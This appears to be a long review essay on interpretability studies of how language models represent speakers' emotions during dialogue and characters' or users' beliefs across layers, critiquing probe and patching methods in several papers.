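The researchers used eight user messages that each end with "What do you think?". In one, the user's boss has fired them without warning after fifteen years. In another, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop just before the question and at the colon after "Assistant". The correlation between the two sets was only 0.11.

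Only some emotions carried over to the colon. The model seemed to be preparing a reply that would match a user's excitement but answer criticism calmly. The "loving" vector was much more active at the colon than at the full stop in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors' activations over those tokens. The values at the colon predicted these averages better (r = 0.87) than the values at the user's full stop did (r = 0.59). So the colon mostly carries the emotional tone of the coming reply, which is related to the user's emotion but distinct from it.

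The correlation of 0.11 may not be typical of conversations, because the researchers chose messages for which the two emotions should differ. The "loving" vector may also have lowered it. If the correlation pools all the emotions, a vector that rises by the same amount in every prompt reduces it, even though that rise gives no information about any particular user. Correlating each emotion separately across many more prompts would avoid this.

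The three correlations also fit together oddly. If they all came from the same values, the full stop and the colon together would explain this share of the variance in the reply's emotion:

(0.87² + 0.59² − 2 × 0.11 × 0.87 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.11²) ≈ 1.00

Twenty tokens of sampled text are very unlikely to be perfectly predictable. Sofroniew and colleagues probably used different emotions, or a different scale, for the 0.11 than for the other two figures. The gap between 0.87 and 0.59 is better evidence because both measure how well one token predicts the same replies.

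A longer exchange from the model's evaluations shows the same difference between speakers. A user writes an excited message full of exclamation marks, and the Assistant answers warmly. The "happy" vector is active on both turns. The "calm" vector is inactive on the user's message but active on the reply, starting at the colon. Averaging the "calm" activation over the whole conversation would give a moderate value that describes neither speaker.

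### Present speaker and other speaker

In ordinary conversations the two speakers' emotions are related, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a language model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly assigned emotion for each speaker, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. The dialogues run for six to ten exchanges, use the same 100 topics as the stories, and are supposed to make both emotions clear without naming them. The researchers then relabeled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant".

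From these dialogues they computed four kinds of vector, by crossing whose emotion the label describes with whose turn the activations come from:

| | Activations from the user's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Label: the user's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Label: the assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for the user's fear on the assistant's turns, for instance, is in essence

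average activation on the assistant's turns when the user is afraid − the same average over all the user's emotions

Because the emotions are random, frightened users talk to assistants in every mood, so the assistant's own mood should mostly cancel out. This leaves the effect of the user's fear on the model's activations while the assistant is speaking.

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar. For example, the direction for a sad user on the user's turns was nearly the same as the direction for a sad assistant on the assistant's turns. The two other-speaker vectors were also very similar. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion, taken from the same turns, were nearly orthogonal.

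When a model processes a calm reply to a frightened user, its activations may contain a "calm" part along the present-speaker direction and an "afraid" part along the other-speaker direction. A present-speaker probe for fear would barely respond to the "afraid" part, because the probe's direction is at right angles to it. The probe would therefore miss the user's fear, even though the same activations contain it.

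The near-orthogonality is not very surprising by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The match between the vectors from the user's turns and those from the assistant's turns is more informative, because they would be very unlikely to agree across 171 emotions unless the model represents both speakers in a similar way. The other-speaker vectors are also arranged much like the present-speaker ones, so two emotions with similar vectors in one set tend to have similar vectors in the other.

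The story-based emotion vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues used for most of their study, are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors. Across more than 6,000 transcripts from the model's evaluations, the activations of story vectors and present-speaker vectors had an average correlation of 0.65. On prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, the two also agreed well for most emotions, but poorly for "calm" and "loving". Story vectors are therefore unreliable for tracking a user's mood during the assistant's reply.

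"Present speaker" is also a slightly loose description of what these vectors follow. In one transcript, a user says that everything is terrible, and the "sad" vector is strongly active where the Assistant replies, "I'm sorry you're going through a rough time". The Assistant is speaking about the user's troubles, so the sadness could be either party's. Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion relevant to the words at hand the "operative" emotion. On most turns, but not always, it is the speaker's own.

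### "Person 1" and "Person 2"

The model could have one representation for users and another for assistants, since chatbot training treats the two very differently. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names such as "Person 1" and "Person 2". They presented the dialogues both as plain transcripts and as a story the Assistant tells at a user's request. Both versions produced vectors very similar to the originals.

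So these vectors distinguish the person speaking from the person listening, largely regardless of which one is the user. A probe on the present-speaker direction for anger would respond to an angry user, an angry assistant or an angry character in a quoted script. To attribute the anger to the user, a researcher also has to know whose turn the token is in.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model learned this distinction before its training as an assistant, from the many conversations in ordinary text. That seems likely, given that the names made so little difference. However, they accept that the model may have representations specific to the Assistant that their method missed. The dialogues are poorly suited to finding such representations, because a language model wrote them to order and the AI character could be vindictive, infatuated or drowsy. If Claude represents its own replies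 in a special way, it may not do so when reading about an assistant that behaves so differently.

The dialogues also have only two speakers. In a group chat with three people, "the other speaker" could mean either of two people. The model might use one direction for all the listeners or only for the last person who spoke, or it might need to link each emotion to a name. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that the model retrieves the right emotion when a text mentions one of two people again, so it can somehow link emotions to people. Repeating the dialogue experiment with three speakers would show whether the other-speaker vectors help it do this.

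### Evidence from one layer

These results come mainly from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues compare layers in other experiments, such as the paired prompts, but report no layer-by-layer results for the eight messages or the speaker vectors. The depth at which the model begins to separate the two speakers' emotions is therefore unknown.

We might expect the separation to develop with depth. The word "furious" has the same embedding whoever says it, and on the assistant's turns, information about the user's emotion has to arrive through attention unless the assistant's own words reveal it. Other-speaker vectors might therefore become useful in later layers than present-speaker vectors, and the two kinds might be more alike in early layers. Computing all four kinds of vector at every layer would test both predictions.

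Sofroniew and colleagues obtained indirect evidence about the Assistant colon by running the same prompts through Claude before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. At the colon, post-training raised the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". These differences grew from the early layers to the mid-late ones. They take this as support for the idea that later layers at the colon reflect the planned reply, since post-training changes how the Assistant replies. But each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so small changes throughout the model could also add up to larger differences in later layers, whatever those layers represent.

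### The other speaker's emotion, or a reaction to it?

An other-speaker vector might represent the user's fear or the reassurance a frightened user usually receives. The dialogues cannot fully separate the two, because the vector comes from activations on the assistant's words, which change when the user is frightened.

Steering shows that the vectors contain at least some of the reaction. Sofroniew and colleagues greeted the model with "Hi, Claude." and added either kind of vector while it wrote up to 50 tokens. With the present-speaker "afraid" vector, the model wrote as if it were frightened and asked for help. With the other-speaker "afraid" vector, it wrote "You're safe." The other-speaker "angry" vector led to an apology and the "nervous" one to "Don't worry, I'm here to help." All three other-speaker replies would make sense if the user had just expressed the emotion.

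Sofroniew and colleagues report results for twelve emotions and describe six as having clear effects. Some of the other replies make little sense. With the other-speaker "calm" vector, for example, the model began talking about unnamed people who are "just so perfect".

For those six emotions, the researchers also looked for the present-speaker vectors most similar to each other-speaker vector:

| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest present-speaker vectors (cosine similarity) |
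|---|---|
| Angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Happy | astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |
| Loving | grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Proud | amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
| Afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |

The entries for anger and pride look like natural reactions. The entries for happiness are stranger, and may come from how the researchers made the dialogues. Many of the topics are bad news, such as an eviction notice or a rejected scholarship application. Because the researchers assigned emotions at random, some users are happy about this news, and astonishment or horror would be a reasonable response.

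The similarities are also modest. The highest is 0.355, between the vectors for an angry other speaker and a "sorry" present speaker, so the present-speaker vector accounts for only about 13% of the other-speaker vector's squared length (0.355²). Several present-speaker vectors together could account for more. A good test would remove everything the 171 present-speaker vectors can explain and check whether the remainder still distinguishes angry users from frightened ones. If it does, the model represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's emotional reaction to it.

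The reaction also seems to balance the other speaker's intensity. When the other speaker's emotion is high in arousal, the similar present-speaker emotions tend to be low in arousal, and vice versa (r = −0.47). Valence shows no such relationship (r = 0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may help regulate the intensity of a conversation, but they warn that the pattern could come from the generated dialogues, because the model that wrote them may have done better when the two assigned emotions went together naturally.

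### The user's emotion 400 tokens into the reply

The other-speaker vectors show that some information about the user's emotion is available during the reply. Because they are averaged over whole turns, they don't show whether the information is there at every token or how long it lasts. Zhang and Zhong tried to measure how long it lasts in Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B.

They gave the models messages from their Reddit-style test set and let them write replies of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to predict the emotion of the user's original message from the activation at a single token of the reply. The probe receives both the activation k tokens into the reply (h_k) and a learned vector for k, so it can read the emotion differently at different distances. They trained it on random positions from the whole reply and tested it on positions from 0 to 400.

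The probe could still detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply, but its accuracy declined with distance. The signals for anger and fear lasted longest, while those for joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded quickly, although the models represent it very similarly to anger. Zhang and Zhong present the accuracies as smoothed curves. They do not state which layer they probed, so the result cannot be assigned to a layer.

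It is also unclear how much the probe learned about the user. A reply to a frightened person may still be offering reassurance after 300 tokens, so anyone who saw only the reply could often guess how the user felt. The reply also stays on the user's topic, so if frightened messages are often about illness, a probe can do well by detecting that topic. Zhang and Zhong attribute the long-lasting signal for negative emotions to the calming, explanatory or sympathetic tone that the models maintain. If they are right, the probe predicts the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the reply.

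In another experiment, they had Qwen3-32B classify the emotion of each reply and compared it with the emotion of the user's message. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B replied to joyful messages with joy 81% of the time, but to angry messages with anger only 18% of the time. For LLaMA 3.2-3B the figures were 58% and 16%. If the probe succeeded only because the reply had the same emotion as the message, it should have done better on joy than on anger late in the reply, but it did worse. This result fits two explanations. The model's replies to anger may have a style of their own, such as patient explanation, which the probe learned to associate with angry users, or the activations may contain the user's anger itself.

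Reply length could also be a problem, because only long replies reach position 400. If joyful messages usually get short replies and frightened messages get long ones, most replies that long will be to frightened users. Because the probe also receives the position, it can learn to predict "fear" more often late in the reply. Its accuracy would then stay high on fear and fall on joy, even if the activations contained no information about the user. Testing the probe on equal numbers of replies for each emotion at every position would rule this out.

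A better experiment would use the same reply after different messages. For instance, an angry user and a cheerful user could both ask how to reset a router and receive the same neutral list of steps. As with the Tylenol and marriage prompts, any difference in the later activations would have to come from the user's message.

Stories raise a similar problem. *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, follows a model's activations at the last token of each sentence and finds that they move as the emotions in the story change. The researchers compared this movement with the model's own ratings of six emotions in the story so far. Because those ratings describe the story as a whole, they don't show whether the model keeps representing a character's grief while the narrator describes the weather.

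### Emotions that the speaker does not express

If a model continuously represents a speaker's emotion, a probe should be able to detect it even while the speaker talks about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a probe using five kinds of dialogue. Each dialogue begins with a short introduction that describes how one speaker feels, but that speaker's words express the emotion in only one of the five kinds. The researchers trained a single logistic regression on that speaker's turns from all five kinds to choose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%.

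| What the speaker says after the introduction | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Words that naturally express the emotion | 71.3% |
| Words that display a different emotion and hide the real one | 76.0% |
| Neutral dialogue on an unrelated topic | 38.6% |
| A story whose characters have a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Remarks about someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe does better on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, which is strange if it detects the speaker's emotion, because expressing the emotion should make it easier to detect. The probe's success on hidden emotions may therefore be weaker evidence for a continuous state than it first appears.

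The way the researchers made the texts may explain these results. In four of the five kinds, a language model wrote the introduction and the speaker's words together. When the speaker was to hide the emotion or discuss someone else's, the researchers told the model to keep the speaker's own emotion out of the dialogue. For the stories, they asked only that the characters show a different emotion. In all three kinds, the model had information about the speaker's emotion as it wrote, so small clues could have ended up in the text. A speaker who hides desperation about medical bills may still mention money or the next promotion. For the neutral dialogues, the model wrote only the introduction, which was attached to an existing conversation. The speaker's words could therefore contain hardly any clues, and accuracy was only about half as high.

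The 38.6% score is probably the best estimate of how much the activations contain beyond what the words reveal. It is still nearly six times chance, so some information about the introduction reaches the speaker's later words. A classifier given only those words would show how much of the other four scores comes from clues in the text.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers held out a random 10% of the data, so the test texts are of the same five kinds as the training texts. A flexible enough probe could learn a separate clue for each kind. Training on four kinds and testing on the fifth would be a much better test of whether the model uses one representation of the speaker's emotion for all five.

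Sofroniew and colleagues tried the probe on a large collection of natural documents. Its activations were very low, and the passages where they were highest had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers conclude that the probe may have learned peculiarities of its training data. This is sensible, but natural documents rarely begin by stating how a speaker feels, so a probe that had learned to detect the effect of such an introduction would also have low activations on them.

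Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for vectors for hidden emotions, but found vectors linked to denying or not showing an emotion. They used dialogues in which a speaker feels one of 15 emotions but displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations, and averaged the activations by real emotion, as they had for the story vectors. The resulting "anger" vector was most active where someone might be angry but doesn't show it, such as "I am not angry" or "it's okay", and had very little similarity to the story vector for anger. Steering with these vectors tended to make characters deny the emotion. For example, a man whose life had been threatened said "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

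Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors. The average for hidden anger seems to represent the act of not showing anger. If the model kept a speaker's hidden anger active in the same form as expressed anger, that average should have resembled the story vector. The deflection interpretation is less certain for positive emotions, whose vectors were harder to understand, and the researchers could not explain why some of the vectors were also active on strongly positive messages.

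### Held continuously or retrieved when needed

A person's sad mood usually persists while they read a cheerful sentence. A recurrent network could do something similar because it passes a single state from each step to the next. A transformer has no such state, so any information about the user's anger in the vector for the 300th token has to come through attention.

A continuously held emotion would therefore mean that attention brings the information to every token, whether or not it is relevant there. The alternative is that the information stays at the earlier tokens and attention retrieves it only when it is useful. The formula for attention shows how this could work. At each layer, an attention head computes a key k and a value v from the vector of every earlier token, and a query q from the vector of the current one. It then adds up the values:

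output at token t = Σ a(t, s) · v(s), where a(t, s) is proportional to exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d)

Here s runs over token t and all the tokens before it, d is the number of entries in each key, and the weights a(t, s) add up to 1. The weight is large when the query matches the key.

Suppose a user writes that they are furious about their router, and the reply lists six steps before ending with an apology. At the fourth step, an attention head might give "furious" a weight of 0.001, since the word doesn't help to predict the next instruction. Just before the apology, the head might give it a weight of 0.4. The value vector for "furious" is the same both times, so it contributes 400 times as much just before the apology as it does at the fourth step. A probe at the fourth step would probably find no anger, although the model could retrieve it at any time.

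Sofroniew and colleagues favour this account. They suggest that any lasting representation of a character's emotion may be implicit in the keys and values, or may have a nonlinear form that their probes cannot detect. In their view, an assistant's apparently steady mood over a conversation may come from the model reactivating similar emotion concepts at each step.

The marriage prompt supports retrieval. Activation along the "happy" direction faded during the sentence about the party and returned at the colon after "Assistant", but a mood held continuously along that direction should not have faded. Emotions that reappear when a text mentions someone again also fit retrieval.

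Activations can also change within a few words. In a long coding session, the "happy" vector was active where the Assistant noted in its reasoning that the user wanted to continue. Where it noted that the session had used 501,000 tokens, the "happy" activation fell and the "desperate" activation rose. This looks more like a response to each phrase than a stable mood. But Sofroniew and colleagues chose this example from the transcripts with the highest activations, which are likely to include sharp changes.

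The evidence for a continuous state is weaker, because the results that seem to support it could also come from retrieval. Zhang and Zhong's probe may have read the tone of the reply. The 38.6% accuracy on neutral dialogues is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't require a state active at every token. Attention might retrieve the emotion at a few places, such as the start of the speaker's turn, and a probe that uses activations from the whole turn could pick it up there.

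The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. The weights in the formula are never exactly zero, so a little information about the user's anger can reach every later token even if the model doesn't use it. With enough training data, a probe might detect this trace throughout the reply. This would show only that the information is present, so it is more useful to measure how much stronger it becomes where the emotion matters.

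A researcher could make that measurement with the router example by placing the same reply after an angry message and a cheerful one, then comparing the activations at every token and layer. If the state is continuous, the difference should stay fairly steady throughout the list of steps. If the model instead retrieves the state when needed, the difference should be small and grow just before a sentence such as "I'm sorry for the trouble". The comparison should include the other-speaker directions, since the user is no longer speaking.

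Blocking attention from the reply to the user's message would then show where the information comes from. If the difference disappears, the model was attending to the user's words each time. If some of it remains, earlier tokens of the reply or the markers before it must have carried the information, much as the commas did in the experiments by Tigges and colleagues. The model would then be copying information about the user's anger forward through the conversation, even if few of the tokens in between showed it clearly.

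## Where are beliefs, knowledge and intentions represented?

Researchers have traced this kind of retrieval in more detail for beliefs than for emotions. Beliefs are easier to study this way because a story can specify exactly what each character has seen, so labelling a character's beliefs takes less guesswork than labelling the character "sad" or "afraid". However, beliefs often match the facts, so the stories and labels have to distinguish what a character believes from what is true.

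### Labels for one false-belief story

Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves the key to a box. A researcher could train probes for three labels: where the key is, where Anna thinks it is, and where Ben thinks it is. Ben's belief matches the key's actual location, so the researcher would need more than one version of the story to tell all three labels apart.

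| Version | Key's location | Anna's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is away when Ben moves the key to the box | box | drawer | box |
| Anna watches Ben move the key to the box | box | box | box |
| Anna is away when Ben moves the key, but finds it after he leaves and puts it back in the drawer | drawer | drawer | box |

A probe for Ben's belief and a probe for the key's location would have identical labels in the first two versions but different labels in the third. The researcher also has to swap the drawer and the box in half the stories, because Ben's belief would otherwise always be "box". Word order is also a problem, since the key always ends up in the container mentioned last. Knowledge needs its own label. Ben knows where the key is in the first two versions, and Anna knows in the last two.

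Most belief probes do not name a location. The model reads the story followed by a statement such as "The key is in the box", and the probe predicts whether the statement is true from someone's point of view. Let m be 1 if the statement matches the key's final location, and let s be 1 if Anna saw the last move. In the first two versions,

the statement is true if m = 1, and Anna believes it if m = s

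Anna's label has the same structure as the earlier example with "not" and "sad", so if the four cases are equally common, a weighted sum of m and s can be right at most 75% of the time. A linear probe can decode the truth as soon as the model represents m, but it can decode Anna's belief reliably only once the model has combined m with s. We should expect her belief to become decodable later than the truth, simply because computing it takes an extra step.

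### Belief probes in 2024 and 2025

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used this design with stories from BigToM, a test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story and a statement about the milk, without asking a question, and read the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe on the protagonist's belief and another on the view of an "oracle", an all-knowing observer.

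Many heads encoded the oracle's view. They were in all but the initial layers, and those in the middle layers were the most accurate. For the protagonist's belief, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. This is above the 75% limit, so these heads probably combine the state of the milk with what Noor saw. Picking the best of so many heads slightly overstates its accuracy, but luck is unlikely to explain a whole group in the middle layers.

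Zhu and colleagues take the oracle's view to be the model's own belief. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the result as a distinction between self and other. But the oracle label records only whether a statement is true in the story, so "truth in the story" is a safer name for what the probe detects. Mistral's answers also tended to follow the truth. It answered 95% of the questions correctly when the protagonist's belief was true and only 33% when it was false, even though some of its heads carried the information needed in both cases.

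*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families and probed the residual stream instead of individual heads. Probes could decode the truth from the first layers, and their accuracy quickly approached 100%. The protagonist's belief was hard to decode in early layers and easier in intermediate ones. The best probes for belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. The Pythia-12B score is well below 75%, so it is weak evidence that the model represents the protagonist's belief. Chat training raised accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in the 70B model.

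The early success on truth is suspicious because even Pythia-70m, a tiny model, reached 95%, and it seems unlikely that such a model can follow a story about swapped milk. The answer may be predictable from the statements alone. If the events in these stories usually spoil the protagonist's plan, as the almond milk does, true statements will tend to describe unwelcome outcomes. Training a probe on the statements without the stories would test this. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling cannot detect a cue that correlates with the real labels.

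They also varied the prompt. The protagonist's belief became harder to decode when they put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant second statement or, surprisingly, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It became easier to decode when they told the model what the protagonist had believed at first. Accuracy at decoding whether the statement was true stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. They conclude that representations of others' beliefs are brittle. Part of the difference may again come from the labels, since a probe for the protagonist's belief fails if either of its two ingredients becomes harder to read.

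Later work based on models' answers rather than probes supports the finding that size matters. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on false-belief tasks rises with size within the Olmo2 family. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models can work out a character's belief from what the character saw. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or relied on which event came last, while three with about 7 billion succeeded regardless of the order of events.

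*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied Zhu's method to videos in which two agents move between three rooms on a small grid, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. The researchers trained a probe on every attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video at the last token. Many heads from the middle layers to the final ones captured the protagonist's belief, but none in the initial layers did. One head in layer 28 separated all four combinations of belief and truth. The heads that capture belief extend to later layers than in Mistral, and Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that beliefs in such a simple world pass easily to the final layers.

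This result is less secure than the text-only ones for two reasons. First, the labels combine the belief with the perspective of the video, so an example can count as incorrect because the video shows the wrong agent's view. A head could then score well partly by detecting which view it received. Second, the training and validation data came from only 148 samples, a quarter of them for validation. If each of those 37 counted once, we would expect one or two of the model's roughly thousand heads to reach 76% by chance. The general rise in scores from the middle layers onwards is therefore better evidence than any one head's score.

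### The lookback mechanism

Probes show that some heads carry information about beliefs, but they don't show how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They applied activation patching to Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, using sets of 80 stories for which the model answers correctly. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

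The researchers propose that the model answers in four steps.

1. It marks each character, object and drink with its place in the order. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. These marks are called ordering IDs.
2. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which then holds the combination "second character, second object, second drink".
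3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their IDs also reach the last token. There they form a query that matches the key at "coffee", and attention brings back the ID "second drink".
4. The last token uses "second drink" to find the matching token again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both "lookbacks". In each, the model has placed one copy of an ID beside the information it may need and another at a later token, so that attention can match the two copies.

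The best evidence comes from copying the last token's activation from a different story into the original one. In the different story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. If the copied activation contains the answer, the model should answer "tea" to the original question. If it contains only the ID "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues found that the model answered "beer" when they copied the activation at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" after layer 56.

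So for almost twenty layers, the last token represents Carla's belief only as a position in the story. A probe for this belief might fail at layer 40 if it was trained to name the drink, but would probably succeed if it was trained to tell the first drink from the second.

The researchers located the earlier steps the same way. The IDs of the characters and objects are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and their combination is at the drink token in layers 33 to 38. By layer 34, copies of the IDs from the question have reached the last token.

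These stories test knowledge more than false belief. Bob may not know what is in the cup, in which case the right answer is "unknown", but he is never mistaken about it. To answer that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the model has to match a character and an object with a drink. It would have to do the same if asked what Carla poured. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs.

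They also studied stories that specify who can see whom. If Bob cannot observe Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. The researchers copied activations into this story from a version in which Bob can observe her. Copying them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23, while copying them at the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but copying activations at both sets of tokens worked from layer 10 onwards.

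Prakash and colleagues explain the gap as another lookback. From layer 24 to layer 31, the sentence about visibility holds one copy of an ID and the later tokens hold the other. Patching only one copy creates a mismatch, so the lookup fails. This failure could suggest that the model had lost the information about what Bob can see, when it was still retrieving it.

### One store of values, read from different perspectives

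Steele and colleagues used texts in which a character's belief contradicts the facts, which doesn't happen in the lookback stories. One example is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". The two sentences appear in random order, and the model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual colour.

They first searched for a small set of directions that carries the colour, by testing which directions change the model's answer when their values are swapped between two texts. Directions found from questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality 87 to 95% as effectively in the three base models they compared. The models therefore seem to store "blue" in much the same form whether it is a belief or a fact. This is not very surprising, since a separate code for every combination of colour and believer would be very wasteful.

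The model selects whose perspective to answer from, Anna's belief or reality, at the last token of the question. Researchers took the activation from a text about a belief involving a different object and colour, and copied a small part of it, the part along a set of "belief directions", into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed, not the colour from the other text. The copied part therefore made the model use the believed colour but did not encode a particular colour. A different set of directions made the model use the true colour. When the researchers removed the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero.

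In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished colours in the belief sentence from colours in the reality sentence with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. This accuracy alone does not show that the model separates belief from reality at that word, because the probe may only detect that "believes" or "in reality" came earlier in the sentence. The patching results indicate that the model's answer depends on a selection it makes later, at the question.

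Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. In the inferred case, two characters paint an object different colours, Carol sees only one of the characters do it, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Carol thinks. Changing whom she sees changed the model's answer 99% of the time. The directions representing the colour largely overlapped for the two kinds of belief, although the overlap was weaker in one direction in Qwen's chat version. Lookbacks would explain how the model arrives at an inferred belief, but it doesn't need them for a stated one.

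In 2024, Zhu and Bortoletto read a single token at the end of a statement, where their probes could not distinguish a stored value from the perspective under which the model reads it. The newer experiments correct this by separating the two, but they use very simple texts. Their main results for Qwen come from the 14B model because Qwen2.5-7B answered accurately enough on only one of the five text samples tried.

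### Beliefs, desires and intentions in dialogue

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare beliefs with desires and intentions across layers, and it does so for both speakers in a dialogue. In one set of dialogues, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood, and in the other, one person tries to persuade another. The researchers ran each dialogue through one copy of a model, passed one layer's activations to a second copy, and asked that copy about a speaker's mental state.

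Accuracy was highest in the early layers for most mental states. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the first negotiator's desires was 37% at layer 0, 41% at layer 2, 22% at layer 10 and 2% at layer 24. For the belief of the person being persuaded, it fell from 58% at layer 0 to 3% at layer 27. The researchers conclude that models encode these states mostly in their shallow layers.

The method does not support this conclusion, because the second copy is a complete language model. Given activations from layer 0, it receives something close to the text of the dialogue and can infer the speakers' desires from that, so the layer-0 scores are close to the models' baseline scores in most cases. Scores may decline in later layers only because the second copy cannot process activations in a format that normally occurs much deeper in the network.

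Intentions show a different pattern in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the persuader's intention was 41% at layer 0, 44% at layer 10 and 36% at layer 27, while accuracy on the other person's belief fell from 81% to 27%. The model may keep information about intentions in a form that changes less from layer to layer. But if a few intentions are much more common than the rest, the second copy could reach such scores by guessing them. Training a linear probe at each layer, and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common intention, would better show where intentions are represented.

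### The user's attributes and the user's beliefs

Chat models also carry information about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, an interface that displays a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. Each estimate has a confidence from 0 to 100%. Users can correct an estimate, for example by pinning the gender to "male", and the chatbot then rewrites its reply.

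None of these four attributes is a mental state. A user's age stays the same throughout a conversation, so a probe can draw on every message, but a belief may change in a single turn. Suppose a user thinks their flight leaves at nine, and the assistant tells them the airline has moved it to seven. The evidence from earlier messages is then out of date, and a probe that pools the whole conversation will tend to predict the old belief.

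A probe for knowledge may instead detect a user attribute that correlates with it. For example, a probe trained to detect whether users know what a beta blocker is may have learned to detect education or profession, since both make that knowledge more likely. Comparing the same user before and after an explanation of the term would remove this problem, because their education and profession stay the same.

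*BASIS* (2026) tests whether models infer a user's beliefs and use them when solving the user's problem. It examines only what the models write, so it cannot locate a belief in a layer. Prompting models to consider the user's mental state generally improved their solutions, which suggests that they often fail to use inferences they can make. In a negotiation example from *CoSToM*, a model correctly infers that the user wants firewood but, under a generic instruction, offers water.

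The best evidence about layers therefore still concerns characters in stories. To test whether the findings carry over to users, a researcher could turn the key story into a conversation. Ben would write that he had moved the key, and the user would later write that they left it in the drawer. The researcher would vary whether the user had seen Ben's message and record the model's activations during the assistant's reply. If the model represents the user's belief as it does Anna's, a probe trained on Anna's belief should also work on the user's.

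### Comparison with the depth profiles for emotion

In Llama-3-70B, the last token's representation specifies a character's belief from 43 to 65% of the model's depth and contains the answer itself after 70%. Emotion probes usually stop improving between 29 and 63% of a model's depth. These ranges overlap, but the studies differ too much to show that models process beliefs and emotions at the same stage.

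| Study | What the researchers read or replaced | Token | Where they found the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Output of each attention head | End of the statement | Truth in all but the initial layers, protagonist's belief in some middle-layer heads |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Residual stream | End of the statement | Truth from the first layers, protagonist's belief from intermediate ones |
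| Li, Liu and colleagues | Output of each attention head | Last token | Protagonist's belief from the middle to the final layers |
| Prakash and colleagues | Residual stream, by patching | Characters and objects, then the drink, then the last token | 25–43%, 41–48%, then 43–65% of depth |
| Steele and colleagues | Directions for the colour, by patching | Token carrying the colour | The same store at five layers from 25 to 75% of depth |
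| Li, Shi and Deng | Activations passed to a second copy of the model | Dialogue history | Mostly the first few layers |

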